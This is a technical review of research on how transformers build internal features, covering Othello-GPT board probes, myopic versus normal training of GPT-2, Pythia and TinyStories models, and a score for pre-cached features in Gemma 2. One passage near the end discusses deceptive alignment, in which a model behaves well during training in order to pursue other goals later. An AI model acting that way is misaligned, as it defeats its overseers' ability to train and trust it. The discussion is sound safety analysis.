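In the toy tasks, each feature became useful at one known point in the sequence. The board game Othello is harder because a model may have to track 64 squares, and how much each square matters for the next token changes from move to move. But we can still work out from the rules exactly when a square matters, which we can rarely do for features of ordinary text.

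In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. The four central squares are filled at the start, so a game has at most 60 moves. Researchers write each game as a sequence of tokens, each naming the square played. The model receives these sequences without the board, the colours or the rules, and learns to predict the next move.

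A model could find the legal moves by working out the whole board, including every flip, or by using learned shortcuts that usually give the right moves. Researchers disagree about how far trained models work out the board.

### The discovery of the board

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT and then fitted probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations. Non-linear probes reached accuracies between 0.88 and 0.98 on models trained on synthetic games, but linear probes reached only 0.76 to 0.79. Li and colleagues also edited the activations so that the probes' output matched a different board. In at least some situations the model's predictions changed to match, which suggests that it uses its representation of the board to predict moves.

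Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained why the linear probes had failed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The model labels discs "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, rather than black or white, so the direction that stands for black before one move stands for white before the next. Linear probes trained to predict "mine" or "yours" were highly accurate by layer 4. This encoding suits a model that uses the same weights at every position, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once the discs are labelled this way.

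A probe can score well on Othello without detecting flips, because the order of the moves shows which squares are full and who played there. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probes with a baseline board on which no disc ever changes colour. On the original Othello-GPT, a linear probe for "mine", "theirs" and "empty" reached an accuracy of 0.99 and closed 92% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score. So the residual stream contains most of the information that flips add to the board.

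*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports further evidence for a board representation from seven kinds of language model trained on Othello. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives the usual account, in which the model first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find the legal moves.

### Boards that allow the same moves

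Researchers often call such a representation a world model. The working definition in *MetaOthello* (2026) is an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generated the data. Othello-GPT meets this definition fairly well if a good probe score is enough. Later critics instead used tests based on the model's behaviour.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that predicting legal moves is weak evidence of a world model. Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A model with no information about the board, which always gives each column a probability of one seventh, still predicts a legal next move in more than 99% of states. Two boards may also allow the same next moves and differ only in the longer sequences they allow.

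Vafa and colleagues tested whether the two models from the original Othello work allow the same continuations after two openings that lead to the same board, and different continuations after openings that lead to different boards. The model trained on championship games did poorly. For most pairs of openings that lead to the same board, it allowed different continuations. The model trained on synthetic games did well on both tests. It also kept producing nearly perfect games when the researchers forced moves other than the ones it had chosen, while the championship model failed immediately.

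People who cite this paper as evidence of fragility tend to leave out the second result. That result matters here because Rofin and colleagues also trained on randomly generated games.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) bears more directly on the question of useless features. Vafa, Chang and colleagues assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned models on 100 labelled examples, and looked at how the models labelled other move sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A model that relies on the board state should give two sequences the same label if they lead to the same board, but should not consistently do so if they lead to different boards.

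On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the pretrained transformer scored 0.703 for treating identical boards alike and 0.624 for telling different boards apart. A transformer fine-tuned in the same way but without pretraining scored 0.708 and 0.843. So pretraining on next moves did not make the model better at recognising identical boards, and it made the model more likely to treat different boards as the same.

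The models were more likely to merge two different boards when the boards had the same legal moves. The pretrained transformer scored 0.458 for telling such boards apart, compared with 0.625 for boards whose legal moves differed. All five architectures in the study showed this gap. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to output the board itself, the predicted board often contained errors but still had the right set of legal moves.

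Despite these results, the model may still represent the rest of the board. In the same paper, the pretrained transformer learned to predict which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for an untrained one. The correct answer depends on all the discs, whether or not they affect the next move. The label test also used only ten-move openings built from rearrangements of the same moves. Boards with the same legal moves may be more alike in other ways too, which would make them harder to tell apart for reasons unrelated to the next token.

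### Useful and useless squares

Rofin and colleagues offer an explanation for both sides of the dispute. If the next-token loss directly trains the model to represent some squares, while its representation of others depends on pre-caching and circuit sharing, the model should represent the whole board, but unevenly.

They call a square useful on a given board if changing the colour of its disc would change the set of legal moves, and useless otherwise. Empty squares are neither. Suppose f1 is empty, g1 holds a black disc, and h1 is the corner beyond it. Black can't capture anything in that direction by playing f1, because g1 is already black, so the colour of h1 makes no difference. If Black plays elsewhere and the row stays the same, White can capture g1 by playing f1 only if h1 is white. If h1 affects no other move, it is useless on Black's turn and can become useful one token later.

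Either mechanism could lead the model to represent h1 before Black's turn. At the position before White's turn, the model might read the board it computed one move earlier, which would be pre-caching. Or the circuit that finds the owner of h1 before White's turn might also run before Black's turn.

The model has six layers and a residual stream of 256 dimensions. Rofin and colleagues trained it on 5.12 million random games, each shown once, and then fitted linear probes for the board. The probes recovered useful squares better than useless ones in every layer, and the gap grew with depth. Rofin and colleagues suggest that the deepest layers are more closely tied to the immediate prediction. If fine-tuning mostly drew on what was left in the last layers, this could also partly explain why the models that Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned treated boards with the same legal moves as alike.

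The gap may have another cause. A disc surrounded by other discs is less likely to affect a legal move, but it may also have changed colour more often, which makes its owner harder to work out. Comparing useful and useless squares whose discs have flipped the same number of times would separate the two explanations.

### Which part of the training signal built the board

To find out where the gap comes from, Rofin and colleagues computed the integrated influence of each part of the gradient, separately for useful and useless squares. The table gives the 95% confidence intervals. Positive values mean that a part helped.

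| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---:|---:|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

The direct part explains most of the difference between useful and useless squares. Going by the midpoints of the intervals, it falls from 7.6 on useful squares to −1.0 on useless ones, a drop of 8.6. The combined influence falls by about the same amount, from 15.6 to 7.2, because the changes in the other two parts are smaller and nearly cancel out.

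On useless squares, only the intervals for the pre-cached and shared parts lie entirely above zero, as the theory predicts. The midpoint of the shared interval is 6.4, about three and a half times the pre-cached midpoint of 1.8. The two intervals overlap slightly, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the shared part probably accounted for most of the effect. On useful squares, the pre-cached part had no clear effect in either direction.

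The larger shared part doesn't prove that circuit sharing mattered more than pre-caching, because that part also includes signal from later positions that read the board below the chosen layer. Untied training would be a better test, but Rofin and colleagues report it only for the toy tasks, and an Othello game has no single point after which a square becomes useful.

Othello also allows sharing between games at the *same* position. The colour of d3 might matter after move 20 in one game and not in another, and the model uses the same weights for both. Rofin and colleagues describe measuring the feature mismatch separately for useful and useless squares but taking the gradient from the whole batch. The direct influence on useless squares can therefore include the effect of games in which the same square was useful. This influence was indistinguishable from zero, which is somewhat surprising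 because one would expect learning to carry over between games. But the interval is wide and extends up to 2.74, so a modest carry-over is still possible.

The definition of a useful square can also miss squares that matter. If a move captures discs in two directions, it remains legal when only one of the captures fails. The disc at the far end of each line can then count as useless, because changing that disc alone doesn't affect whether the move is legal. A predictor could ignore either disc but not both, so some of these squares may still receive a direct signal.

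Rofin and colleagues conclude that the direct part of the gradient causes the bias towards legal moves that Vafa and colleagues found. Their results make this plausible, but they didn't run the fine-tuning test on their own model. Vafa and colleagues also found the bias in recurrent networks, which Rofin and colleagues did not study.

### How far the Othello result goes

All these figures come from one training run, so the confidence intervals don't measure how much the results would vary with another random seed. Values for neighbouring squares in the same model are also unlikely to be independent. The model is smaller than the original Othello-GPT, which has eight layers.

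Because the method takes a lot of computation, Rofin and colleagues measured influence only on the 16 central squares and at every fourth move from the 4th to the 56th. Central squares fill up early and can change colour many times. Discs on the edge have fewer lines through them, and a disc in a corner never changes colour, so the balance between the three parts could be quite different on those squares.

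The results for individual positions were noisy and changed over the course of a game. In later moves, the direct part generally seemed to matter less relative to the pre-cached part. This is odd, because few moves remain late in a game to send a signal back. Rofin and colleagues say the pattern needs more experiments.

### The myopic Othello model

Rofin and colleagues also trained an Othello model myopically, blocking gradients from later losses to earlier positions. Training was much less stable, and the model never performed as well as the normal one. Linear probes recovered the board much less well from the myopic model.

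Removing pre-caching does a lot of damage, which seems to conflict with its small influence in the table. One possible explanation is that myopic training also blocks the signals from later positions that the attribution method counts as shared. Another, also possible on Conditioned Majority, is that the model needed a weak pre-cached signal to start forming a circuit.

Computing the board state might require such a circuit because determining who owns a disc means working out which moves captured it, and each capture depends on the board at that time. A later position can save a lot of computation by reading captures computed at earlier positions. Nanda and colleagues found that Othello-GPT linearly represents which discs are flipped at each move. Myopic training does not reward preparing this information for later moves, although the model may still compute some of it for the immediate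 prediction.

The comparison doesn't prove that the myopic model fell short because it didn't pre-cache the board. A model that predicts moves badly for any reason will probably also represent the board badly. The placement of the stop-gradient, which is uncertain, may also have affected the result. Comparing the two models at the same loss would help, for example by using an early checkpoint of the normal one.

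### Predictions registered in advance

Researchers usually find a feature in a model first and then explain why it is there. A small study posted on LessWrong in 2026 tried to avoid this by publishing some predictions before the models were trained. Its hypothesis was that the residual stream contains a feature if, and only if, the model needs it to predict the next token. Pre-caching and circuit sharing contradict this strict view.

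The study covered seven kinds of data, using transformers with 0.27 to 13 million parameters. It measured how much better a probe did on a trained model than on an untrained one. For two kinds of data, mazes and web logs, the author committed predictions to a public code repository in advance and set an improvement of 0.10 as the threshold for counting a feature as present.

The maze model learned to write paths through eight-by-eight mazes. Late in the path, a probe for the starting cell scored 0.20, compared with 0.05 on the untrained model. The author had predicted that the model would no longer represent the starting cell by then, because the next step depends on the current cell and the goal.

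The author then proposed carry-through as a second way for a feature to be present. Attention copies input tokens forward, so information about them may stay in the residual stream whether or not it is useful. On this view, a useless feature that the model must compute from several tokens should still be absent.

The web-log model was a test of both claims. It learned from sequences of requests to a NASA web server in 1995.

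| Feature | Prediction | Improvement over untrained model |
|---|---|---:|
| Starting cell of the maze | Absent | 0.152 |
| Size of the first response in a web session | Present, by copying | 0.168 |
| Number of large responses so far | Absent | 0.29, or 0.22 after controlling for position |

The size of the first response was present, as predicted. The running count was also present, although the model can't get it by copying a single token. The count tends to rise with position, which explains part of its raw score, but the score stayed well above the threshold after the author allowed for this.

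The author counts two successes for carry-through, but the idea was invented to explain the maze result, so only the web logs tested a prediction made in advance. Carry-through also can't explain the improvement if attention copies input tokens simply because of how transformers are built. An untrained model would then copy them too, and subtracting its score would remove the effect. The improvement has to come from something that changed during training.

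Circuit sharing could be that change. On the first step through a maze, the starting cell is also the current cell, so the model needs it. A head that learns to fetch it for that prediction may keep fetching it at later steps. Carry-through would then be a simple case of circuit sharing. The running count could come from either mechanism if it helps predict some later request, but the study did not use myopic or untied training, so its results don't show which.

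Neither mechanism may be needed to explain the features, because the features may have been useful all along. A session that has had many large responses may well be more likely to have another, in which case the count helps predict the next token. The starting cell of a maze is also related to the current cell, especially on short paths, so a trained model that represents the current cell better would give a better guess at the starting cell without storing it. Othello avoids the first problem because its rules determine which squares affect the next legal move.

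The study is also weak evidence because it is one person's work on toy-scale models, and AI tools wrote much of the code. The author checked that the Othello and music models produced valid sequences, but did not check the maze and web-log models. Even the Othello model predicted a legal move only 82.2% of the time, far less often than the original Othello-GPT.

Some features were absent. One was the position of the beat within the bar in a model trained on Bach, where the trained model improved on the untrained one by only 0.006. The maze model also did not show a distance feature that the author expected to find. Pre-caching and circuit sharing allow useless features to develop but do not require them to, so both are compatible with all of these results. The failed predictions are therefore a problem for the strict hypothesis, but they give little specific support to the two mechanisms.

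## What language models lose without precomputation

The rules of Othello determine which squares matter for the next move, but ordinary text has no such rules to separate useful features from useless ones. Researchers can still train a language model myopically and measure how much worse it predicts than a model trained normally. Wu and colleagues did this with GPT-2 in 2024 and found a small gap. Rofin and colleagues later found a gap six times as large in much smaller models.

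### GPT-2 without the future gradient

Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from random weights on MS MARCO, a collection of web passages and search queries. Each training run made one pass over 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens. The loss is the cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a loss of $L$ corresponds to a typical probability of $e^{-L}$.

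| Model | What it reads from earlier positions | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Normal | Features trained by immediate and later losses | 3.28 | 3.8% |
| Myopic | Features trained without later losses | 3.40 | 3.3% |
| Locally myopic | Features from the frozen normal model | 3.26 | 3.8% |
| No access to the past | Nothing | 5.33 | 0.5% |

The model with no access to the past predicts from the current token alone, so its loss is a baseline for measuring the benefit of context. Normal training lowers the loss by 2.05 from this baseline. Myopic training, which produces a model that never prepares anything for later positions, lowers it by 1.93, about 94% as much. The remaining 0.12 is the estimated myopia gap.

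Wu and colleagues take this as support for the breadcrumbs hypothesis, but the 94% overstates how much the model reuses computed features. Earlier positions also hold the tokens themselves, and a model can learn a lot by reading those directly. A baseline that could read earlier tokens but nothing computed from them would separate the benefit of reading tokens from the benefit of reusing computed features.

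The locally myopic model's loss is only 0.02 lower than the normal model's. This difference is an estimate of the local myopia bonus, the accuracy on the current token that normal training gives up for the sake of later tokens. Training the myopic model better could only raise the estimate, but preparing for later tokens seems to reduce GPT-2's accuracy on the current token only slightly. As noted earlier, a small bonus doesn't mean that the model precomputes little.

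The gap varies along the sequence. Wu and colleagues moved a window through a 100,000-token sample from PG-19, a collection of books, and recorded the loss at each position in the window. The myopic model predicted better at the beginning and worse later on. At the first position, there are no earlier tokens to provide prepared features, so the myopic model has no disadvantage, and its weights are trained only for immediate predictions. As the past gets longer, the normal model has more prepared features to use, and these soon help its predictions more than the work of preparing features hurts them. The overall loss on this sample was 4.67 for the normal model and 4.77 for the myopic one.

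The myopic model falls behind as the context grows, so the gap might well be larger with more than 64 tokens. Current language models read thousands of tokens at once, and an experiment limited to 64 can't show whether the gap would keep growing or level off.

Wu and colleagues also found that, at saved checkpoints of the language model Pythia-410M, the gradient from immediate predictions was consistently larger than the gradient from later losses. They conclude that immediate prediction dominates training. But a smaller gradient can still have a large effect if it keeps pointing in the same direction, and they count the matrices that read from earlier positions as part of the immediate prediction.

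### Does the gap grow with model size?

To test whether larger models depend more on pre-caching, Wu and colleagues trained eight Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, both normally and myopically. Each run used the same 10 million sequences of 64 tokens from the Pile, a large, varied text collection. Among models with at least 70 million parameters, the gap in loss between normal and myopic training grew with model size. *Distillation of ‘Do language models plan for future tokens’* (2024), a summary that one of the researchers reviewed, describes a similar pattern on benchmarks.

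These runs did not start from random weights. The dataset was too small to train the larger models from scratch, so Wu and colleagues began with the published checkpoints, which had already gone through normal training. This makes the size of the gap hard to interpret, for two reasons that pull in opposite directions:

- The starting models already contained pre-cached features. Myopic training stops rewarding these features but doesn't delete them, so some probably survived. The "myopic" models may therefore have gone on using precomputation, which would make the gap too small.
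- The starting models had also come to rely on those features. As the features decayed, the models had to find other ways to predict, while the normally trained models simply continued as before. A model trained myopically from the start might have reached a lower loss, so the gap could also be too large.

The experiment therefore measures how much worse a normal model predicts when the signal that maintained its pre-cached features is removed. The results are good evidence that the larger Pythia models had learned to depend on that signal, but we can't infer from them how well a 2.8-billion-parameter model could predict if it had never received the signal.

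The training settings also varied with size, which may account for part of the trend. The 2.8-billion-parameter model took about 156,000 steps with 64 sequences each, while the models up to 160 million parameters took about 19,500 steps with 512 sequences each. More steps give pre-cached features more time to decay, although the largest model also had the lowest learning rate. The two smallest models, which fall outside the trend, had a learning rate more than three times that of the 70-million-parameter model. Both kinds of training used the same settings at each size, so the comparisons within each size are fair.

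Some informal experiments avoid part of this problem. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes how researchers at the AI company Conjecture trained four normal and four myopic transformers with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, tuning the settings separately for each architecture. Myopic training reduced performance only slightly at 117 million parameters and by more as the models grew, which agrees with both of Wu and colleagues' results. But the post gives no figures and cautions against treating these preliminary runs as strong evidence.

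A reviewer of the *Distillation* post also raised the concern that a myopic model may need more training steps than a normal one. One of the researchers replied that this could only make the myopic model look worse, which strengthened the conclusion that GPT-2 does little pre-caching. That reply works for GPT-2 because the gap there is small. But if myopic models learn more slowly, the growing Pythia gap and the large gap on children's stories may both be exaggerated.

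### Training on children's stories

Rofin and colleagues trained their models on TinyStories, a dataset of children's stories written by GPT-4 in language simple enough for very small models to learn. The models had four layers and a residual stream of 128 dimensions. Each training passage was up to 64 tokens long and came from a random place in a story. Over ten random seeds, the normal models reached a loss of 2.53 ± 0.10, and the myopic models, which were trained without the future gradient, reached 3.29 ± 0.02. These losses correspond to a typical probability for the correct next token of 8.0% in the normal models and 3.7% in the myopic ones.

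They conclude that coherent text generation requires pre-caching. Their evidence is the loss, which measures prediction on existing stories, and they don't report judging the coherence of stories the models wrote. A model this much worse at prediction would plausibly also write worse stories, but the experiment doesn't test this.

To find out what the myopic models lacked, Rofin and colleagues looked at three kinds of feature:

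- **Part of speech**, such as whether a token belongs to a noun or a verb.
- **Dependency role**, which is the word's grammatical relation to another word, such as being the subject of a verb.
- **Place in the story**, from 0 for the first token of the original story to 1 for the last. The model sees only a passage from the story, so it has to infer this from the content.

Probes recovered nearly all of these features about equally well from normal and myopic models. Rofin and colleagues also measured integrated influence at positions 30 to 39 in the normal models. They compared the direct and pre-cached parts of the training signal using a one-sided Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences between paired values. The table shows which part had more influence at each layer, with the p-value.

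| Feature | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Direct, $5.8 \times 10^{-8}$ | Direct, $3.1 \times 10^{-16}$ | Direct, $5.5 \times 10^{-12}$ | Direct, $3.3 \times 10^{-46}$ |
| Dependency role | Direct, $9.4 \times 10^{-18}$ | Direct, $2.5 \times 10^{-34}$ | Direct, $2.9 \times 10^{-37}$ | Direct, $1.1 \times 10^{-80}$ |
| Place in the story | Direct, $4.5 \times 10^{-8}$ | Pre-cached, $1.4 \times 10^{-7}$ | Pre-cached, $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | Direct, 0.049 |

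The grammatical features follow the direct signal in every layer, which makes sense because grammar strongly limits what the next word can be. Together with the probe results, this suggests that a model can learn simple syntax without pre-caching.

The feature for place in the story depends more on pre-caching in the two middle layers. A model might work out the place by combining clues from several sentences, such as the introduction of a character or the solution to a problem, and later positions can reuse the result. Pre-caching began to influence this feature partway through training, and Rofin and colleagues take this as a hint that a circuit involving the feature was forming. The feature probably also helps predict the next token, since stories tend to begin and end with familiar phrases, so it is better described as partly pre-cached.

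The p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is. With ten pairs of values, one for each seed, this test can't give a p-value below 1/1,024, so the tests must have counted several positions or features from the same model as separate observations, which are unlikely to be independent. The layer 4 results also provide little evidence about pre-caching. If they refer to the residual stream after the last layer, where the pre-cached part is always zero, the test only checks whether the direct influence is positive.

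None of these features explains why the myopic models predicted so much worse. They learned syntax about as well as the normal models, and a rough sense of place in the story seems unlikely to account for a gap of 0.76. Information about the people and things in a text might explain it. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* cites research suggesting that language models retrieve facts about a subject when it first appears. After "The Eiffel Tower", for example, a model begins retrieving the tower's location, even though the next word is probably "is". A children's story might similarly require the model to keep track of who owns the red ball. Researchers could test this by probing for such facts in both kinds of model.

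### Why one gap is six times the other

The two experiments differ in almost everything except the length of their sequences.

| | Wu and colleagues | Rofin and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|
| Text | Web passages and queries | Children's stories |
| Layers | 12 | 4 |
| Residual stream dimensions | 768 | 128 |
| Maximum tokens per sequence | 64 | 64 |
| Different training sequences | 4.6 million | 256,000 |
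| Passes through the data | 1 | About 4 |
| Training steps | About 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Normal loss | 3.28 | 2.53 |
| Myopic loss | 3.40 | 3.29 |
| Gap | 0.12 | 0.76 |

Based on size alone, we would expect the opposite result, because GPT-2 has about a hundred times as many weights in its layers, and the Pythia and Conjecture experiments suggest that the gap grows with size. But this trend may not hold for models this small. A model with only four layers has few steps at each position to recompute what earlier positions could have prepared, so it might depend heavily on pre-caching. If so, the gap could shrink at first as models get deeper, then grow as they learn more complicated features.

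The training text may also affect the size of the gap. Children's stories repeat names and objects, so a model can gain a lot by finding earlier mentions and copying what followed them. But myopic training on English can still produce the features that induction heads need, so this repetition doesn't guarantee a large gap.

Rofin and colleagues trained for only about a ninth as many steps, which could explain part of the difference if myopic models learn more slowly. Their training curves show the gap opening very early and staying open, so the myopic models were not close to catching up when training ended. It would still take much longer runs to find out where the two curves level off.

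The most worrying possible explanation is the difference in implementation discussed earlier. Wu and colleagues placed the stop-gradient before the keys and values. If Rofin and colleagues placed it after them, as their description says, their myopic models would have had trouble using earlier tokens as well as preparing for later ones. The gap also appears early, which fits this explanation, because a language model has to use information from earlier tokens almost from the start.

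The published results can't distinguish between these explanations, but a small experiment could. It would train the four-layer model on the same stories with each placement of the stop-gradient, and include the baseline with no access to the past. If the earlier placement reduced the gap to around 0.1, the implementation would explain most of the discrepancy. Until that experiment is run, 0.12 is the better estimate of how much pre-caching helps, because the method used to obtain it still lets the model learn from its past. The estimate only covers one small model and short texts.

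### Circuit sharing in text

Neither group trained language models with separate weights for different positions, so both text experiments remove only pre-caching and leave circuit sharing in place.

Later positions in the myopic GPT-2 model may therefore be using features that came from circuit sharing as well as breadcrumbs. The small gap of 0.12 suggests that GPT-2 can do without most pre-caching, but it doesn't show that every feature GPT-2 reuses was useful at the position where the model computed it.

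The same problem affects the grammatical features in the children's stories. Rofin and colleagues describe them as mostly direct, but their tests compare the direct part only with the pre-cached part, and the shared part might be larger than either. Reporting the shared part's influence would be a useful first step and would not require a new kind of training, because their method already divides the gradient into all three parts.

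### Related experiments on larger models

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a larger version of Wu and colleagues' comparison that trains both normal and myopic language models from scratch. Several recent experiments change how gradients flow through larger models, but each tests something slightly different.

*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* tests whether predicting the next token and preparing for later ones interfere with each other. Its modified transformer inserts an extra token after every real one and uses it to make the prediction. Later positions can attend to the extra token only within a 64-token window, but the real token's keys and values remain available throughout the text. Unlike myopic training, this design preserves the gradient from later losses and directs most of it to the real tokens.

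The experiments used models with 53 million to 1.68 billion parameters and up to 4,096 tokens of context. The modified design lowered the loss by 0.042 in the smallest model and by 0.068 in the largest. At first sight, this suggests that the conflict between the two jobs grows with size. But the extra token also gives the model more computation. A control model had the same extra computation but still used one set of tokens for both prediction and long-term storage:

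| Parameters | Gain over a standard model | Gain over the control |
|---|---:|---:|
| 53 million | 0.042 | 0.021 |
| 131 million | 0.048 | 0.019 |
| 379 million | 0.058 | 0.020 |
| 831 million | 0.067 | 0.021 |
| 1.68 billion | 0.068 | 0.020 |

Compared with the control, the gain stays at about 0.02 at every size. The growth in the total gain therefore seems to come from the extra computation, while the benefit of separating the two jobs hardly changes. That benefit is close to the 0.02 by which preparing for later tokens worsened GPT-2's present predictions. The match may be a coincidence, since the models and data were different, but both results suggest that the preparation does little harm. They don't measure how much it helps later predictions, which the Pythia experiment tried to do.

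Some methods for handling long texts are partly myopic to save memory and computation. *Training-Inference Consistent Segmented Execution for Long-Context LLMs* (2026) splits a text into segments and lets the model retrieve keys and values from much earlier ones. The retrieved keys and values are forward-only, so losses in the current segment can't train the earlier positions to prepare them. If pre-caching matters over long distances, a model trained this way might miss some of its benefits. Comparing it with a version that passes gradients back to the earlier positions would measure how much it misses.

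*Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) blocks gradients between groups of layers instead of between positions. Each group learns from its own loss, so training does little to make lower layers prepare features for higher ones. With four groups, the loss rose by 0.062 to 0.132, depending on the design and model size. The increase was smaller at 400 million parameters than at 125 million in all three designs. This is a reason not to assume that every restriction on gradients raises the loss more in larger models, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Pre-caching remains possible within each group, because gradients can still pass from later positions to earlier ones.

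### Possible uses of myopic models

Circuit sharing weakens Wu and colleagues' argument that myopic models are easier to interpret. But researchers studying a myopic model would at least know that losses at later positions had not trained earlier positions to store information for later use.

The safety argument for myopia comes from concern about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training in order to pursue other goals later. A model that optimizes only its next prediction would seem to have no reason to do this. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains why myopic training gives a weaker guarantee than this suggests. A model may still need to reason about the future to make its next prediction. For example, considering how the opponent will reply helps it predict a strong player's next chess move. A myopic training objective also doesn't guarantee that the resulting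 model will be myopic.

The text used in ordinary pretraining is fixed, so a model can't lower its loss by choosing words that make later text easier to predict. The post calls the absence of this dangerous incentive consequence-blindness. It distinguishes this incentive from the incentive to prepare useful features, which myopic training removes. Training on model-generated text can weaken consequence-blindness, and blocking gradients through attention would not restore it.

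The benefits of myopic training are uncertain, and it would raise GPT-2's loss by 0.12. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, increasing a standard model from 53 million to 131 million parameters lowered the loss by 0.25. By that rough standard, myopic training would cancel about half the improvement from making GPT-2 two and a half times larger. If the Pythia trend also holds for models trained from scratch, myopic training would hurt performance more in the large models whose safety matters most.

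Wu and colleagues also propose switching to a locally myopic model for especially important tokens or near the end of a text, where preparing for later tokens matters less. For GPT-2, the average gain would be only about 0.02. The locally myopic model learns to use features from the normal model but not to produce them for later positions. If it were used in the middle of a text, the normal model would therefore have to process the same token too, roughly doubling the computation for that token. At the last token, the locally myopic model could replace the normal model because there are no later tokens to prepare for.

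## Detecting precomputed features in a finished language model

The attribution method takes too much compute for a large language model, so Rofin and colleagues devised a test that uses only the finished weights. They remove a feature at one position and compare the effect on later predictions with the effect on the immediate one.

### Later effects and the immediate effect

The test runs the model twice on the same text. In the second run, the researchers change the residual stream at position $i$ along the feature's direction $w$, usually by removing the feature. For each following token $x_j$, they compare the two predictions using the KL divergence,

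$$d_j = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{p'(x)}$$

where $p$ is the original prediction and $p'$ the one after the change. The divergence is zero when the two predictions are the same and grows as they move apart. The score is then

$$Q(w) = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

Both runs use the same text, so a changed prediction can't alter the model's later input. Removing the feature can therefore affect later predictions only through attention to position $i$.

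In the recipe example, removing "this number is an oven temperature" at the token "180" should mainly change the prediction of the next token, giving a low $Q(w)$. Removing "the recipe takes three eggs" at the same token should mainly change the later prediction after "Now beat the", giving a high $Q(w)$.

$Q(w)$ adds up the effects on all later tokens, so if removing a feature changed the immediate prediction and nine later ones by the same amount, $Q(w)$ would be 9 rather than 1.

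### Why the score approximates a ratio of influences

Rofin and colleagues argue that $Q(w)$ approximates the pre-cached influence on a feature divided by the direct influence. Let $J$ again be the matrix of derivatives of the residual stream $r_i^k$ with respect to the weights. Let $g_c$ be the derivative of either the immediate loss or the later losses with respect to $r_i^k$. The corresponding part of the gradient is $J^\top g_c$. If the feature is a distance $\Delta$ from its final value, the gradient of the feature mismatch is $\Delta J^\top w$. The influence is the inner product of the two:

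$$I_c = \Delta\, w^\top J J^\top g_c$$

Rofin and colleagues then treat $JJ^\top$ as a single number, which cancels when one influence is divided by the other:

$$\frac{I_{\text{pre-cached}}}{I_{\text{direct}}} \approx \frac{\Delta w \cdot g_{\text{pre-cached}}}{\Delta w \cdot g_{\text{direct}}}$$

Each product on the right estimates how much one of the losses rises when the feature moves by $\Delta w$. If the model's predictions match the true probabilities, the expected rise in loss at a position equals the KL divergence there, and the ratio becomes $Q(w)$.

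The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The change to the feature is small. For a model that fits its data, the divergence then grows with the square of the change, so the estimate is twice the true rise in loss. This error cancels in the ratio. But removing a strongly active feature may be a large change, and the errors may then differ between the immediate and later predictions.
- The model fits its data perfectly. In a real model, removing a feature sometimes lowers the loss, which would mean a negative influence. A KL divergence is never negative, so $Q(w)$ can't show this.
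- $JJ^\top$ acts like a single number. It is really a matrix, and it describes how training on one direction of the residual stream also moves the others. Rofin and colleagues do not discuss this step.
- The model is close to its final weights. $Q(w)$ estimates which signal would repair the feature if someone slightly damaged it in the finished model. A different signal may have built the feature in the first place.

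### Why the score cannot detect circuit sharing

Changing the residual stream at the chosen point affects only what the model computes from it. The shared part of the gradient never passes through that point, so $Q(w)$ leaves out circuit sharing.

The one-weight model shows how misleading $Q(w)$ can be. Normal and myopic training end at the same weight, and in the myopic run circuit sharing alone produced $r_1$. Yet removing $r_1$ changes only the later prediction, so the denominator is zero and $Q(w)$ is infinite, which looks like pure pre-caching. No test of the finished weights could show which kind of training produced them.

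If circuit sharing produces a feature that nothing reads, removing it changes no prediction, so $Q(w)$ is zero divided by zero. The test also misses later positions that read the feature in a lower layer than the one the researchers change.

### The features of Gemma 2

Rofin and colleagues applied the test to Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google with about 2 billion parameters. To find features without choosing them in advance, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rebuilds a residual stream vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Many of these directions are active on a recognisable kind of text, such as French pronouns.

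The autoencoder covered the residual stream at layer 15 and had 16,384 features. For each feature, Rofin and colleagues collected texts that activated it strongly, leaving out near-duplicates. They set the feature to zero at the token where it was most active, measured the change in predictions over a window of ten later tokens, and averaged the score over the texts. They dropped features whose removal had a total effect below 0.05, which left 14,565. The other 1,819 might include features that arose through circuit sharing and have no use where they are most active, but the test can't identify them.

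Features at both ends of the range often had to do with code or the form of a text. These examples use shortened versions of the automatically generated descriptions:

| $Q(w)$ | What activates the feature |
|---:|---|
| 13,710.8 | Class and method definitions in programs |
| 3,308.5 | Code structure and control flow |
| 1,853.5 | Software licences and permissions |
| 756.9 | Colons and other punctuation |
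| 0.663 | Poverty and marginalised communities |
| 0.227 | Events and gatherings |
| 0.013 | Articles and determiners before nouns |
| 0.011 | The article "An" |
| 0.006 | French pronouns |
| 0.002 | HTML or CSS that refers to scripts and stylesheets |

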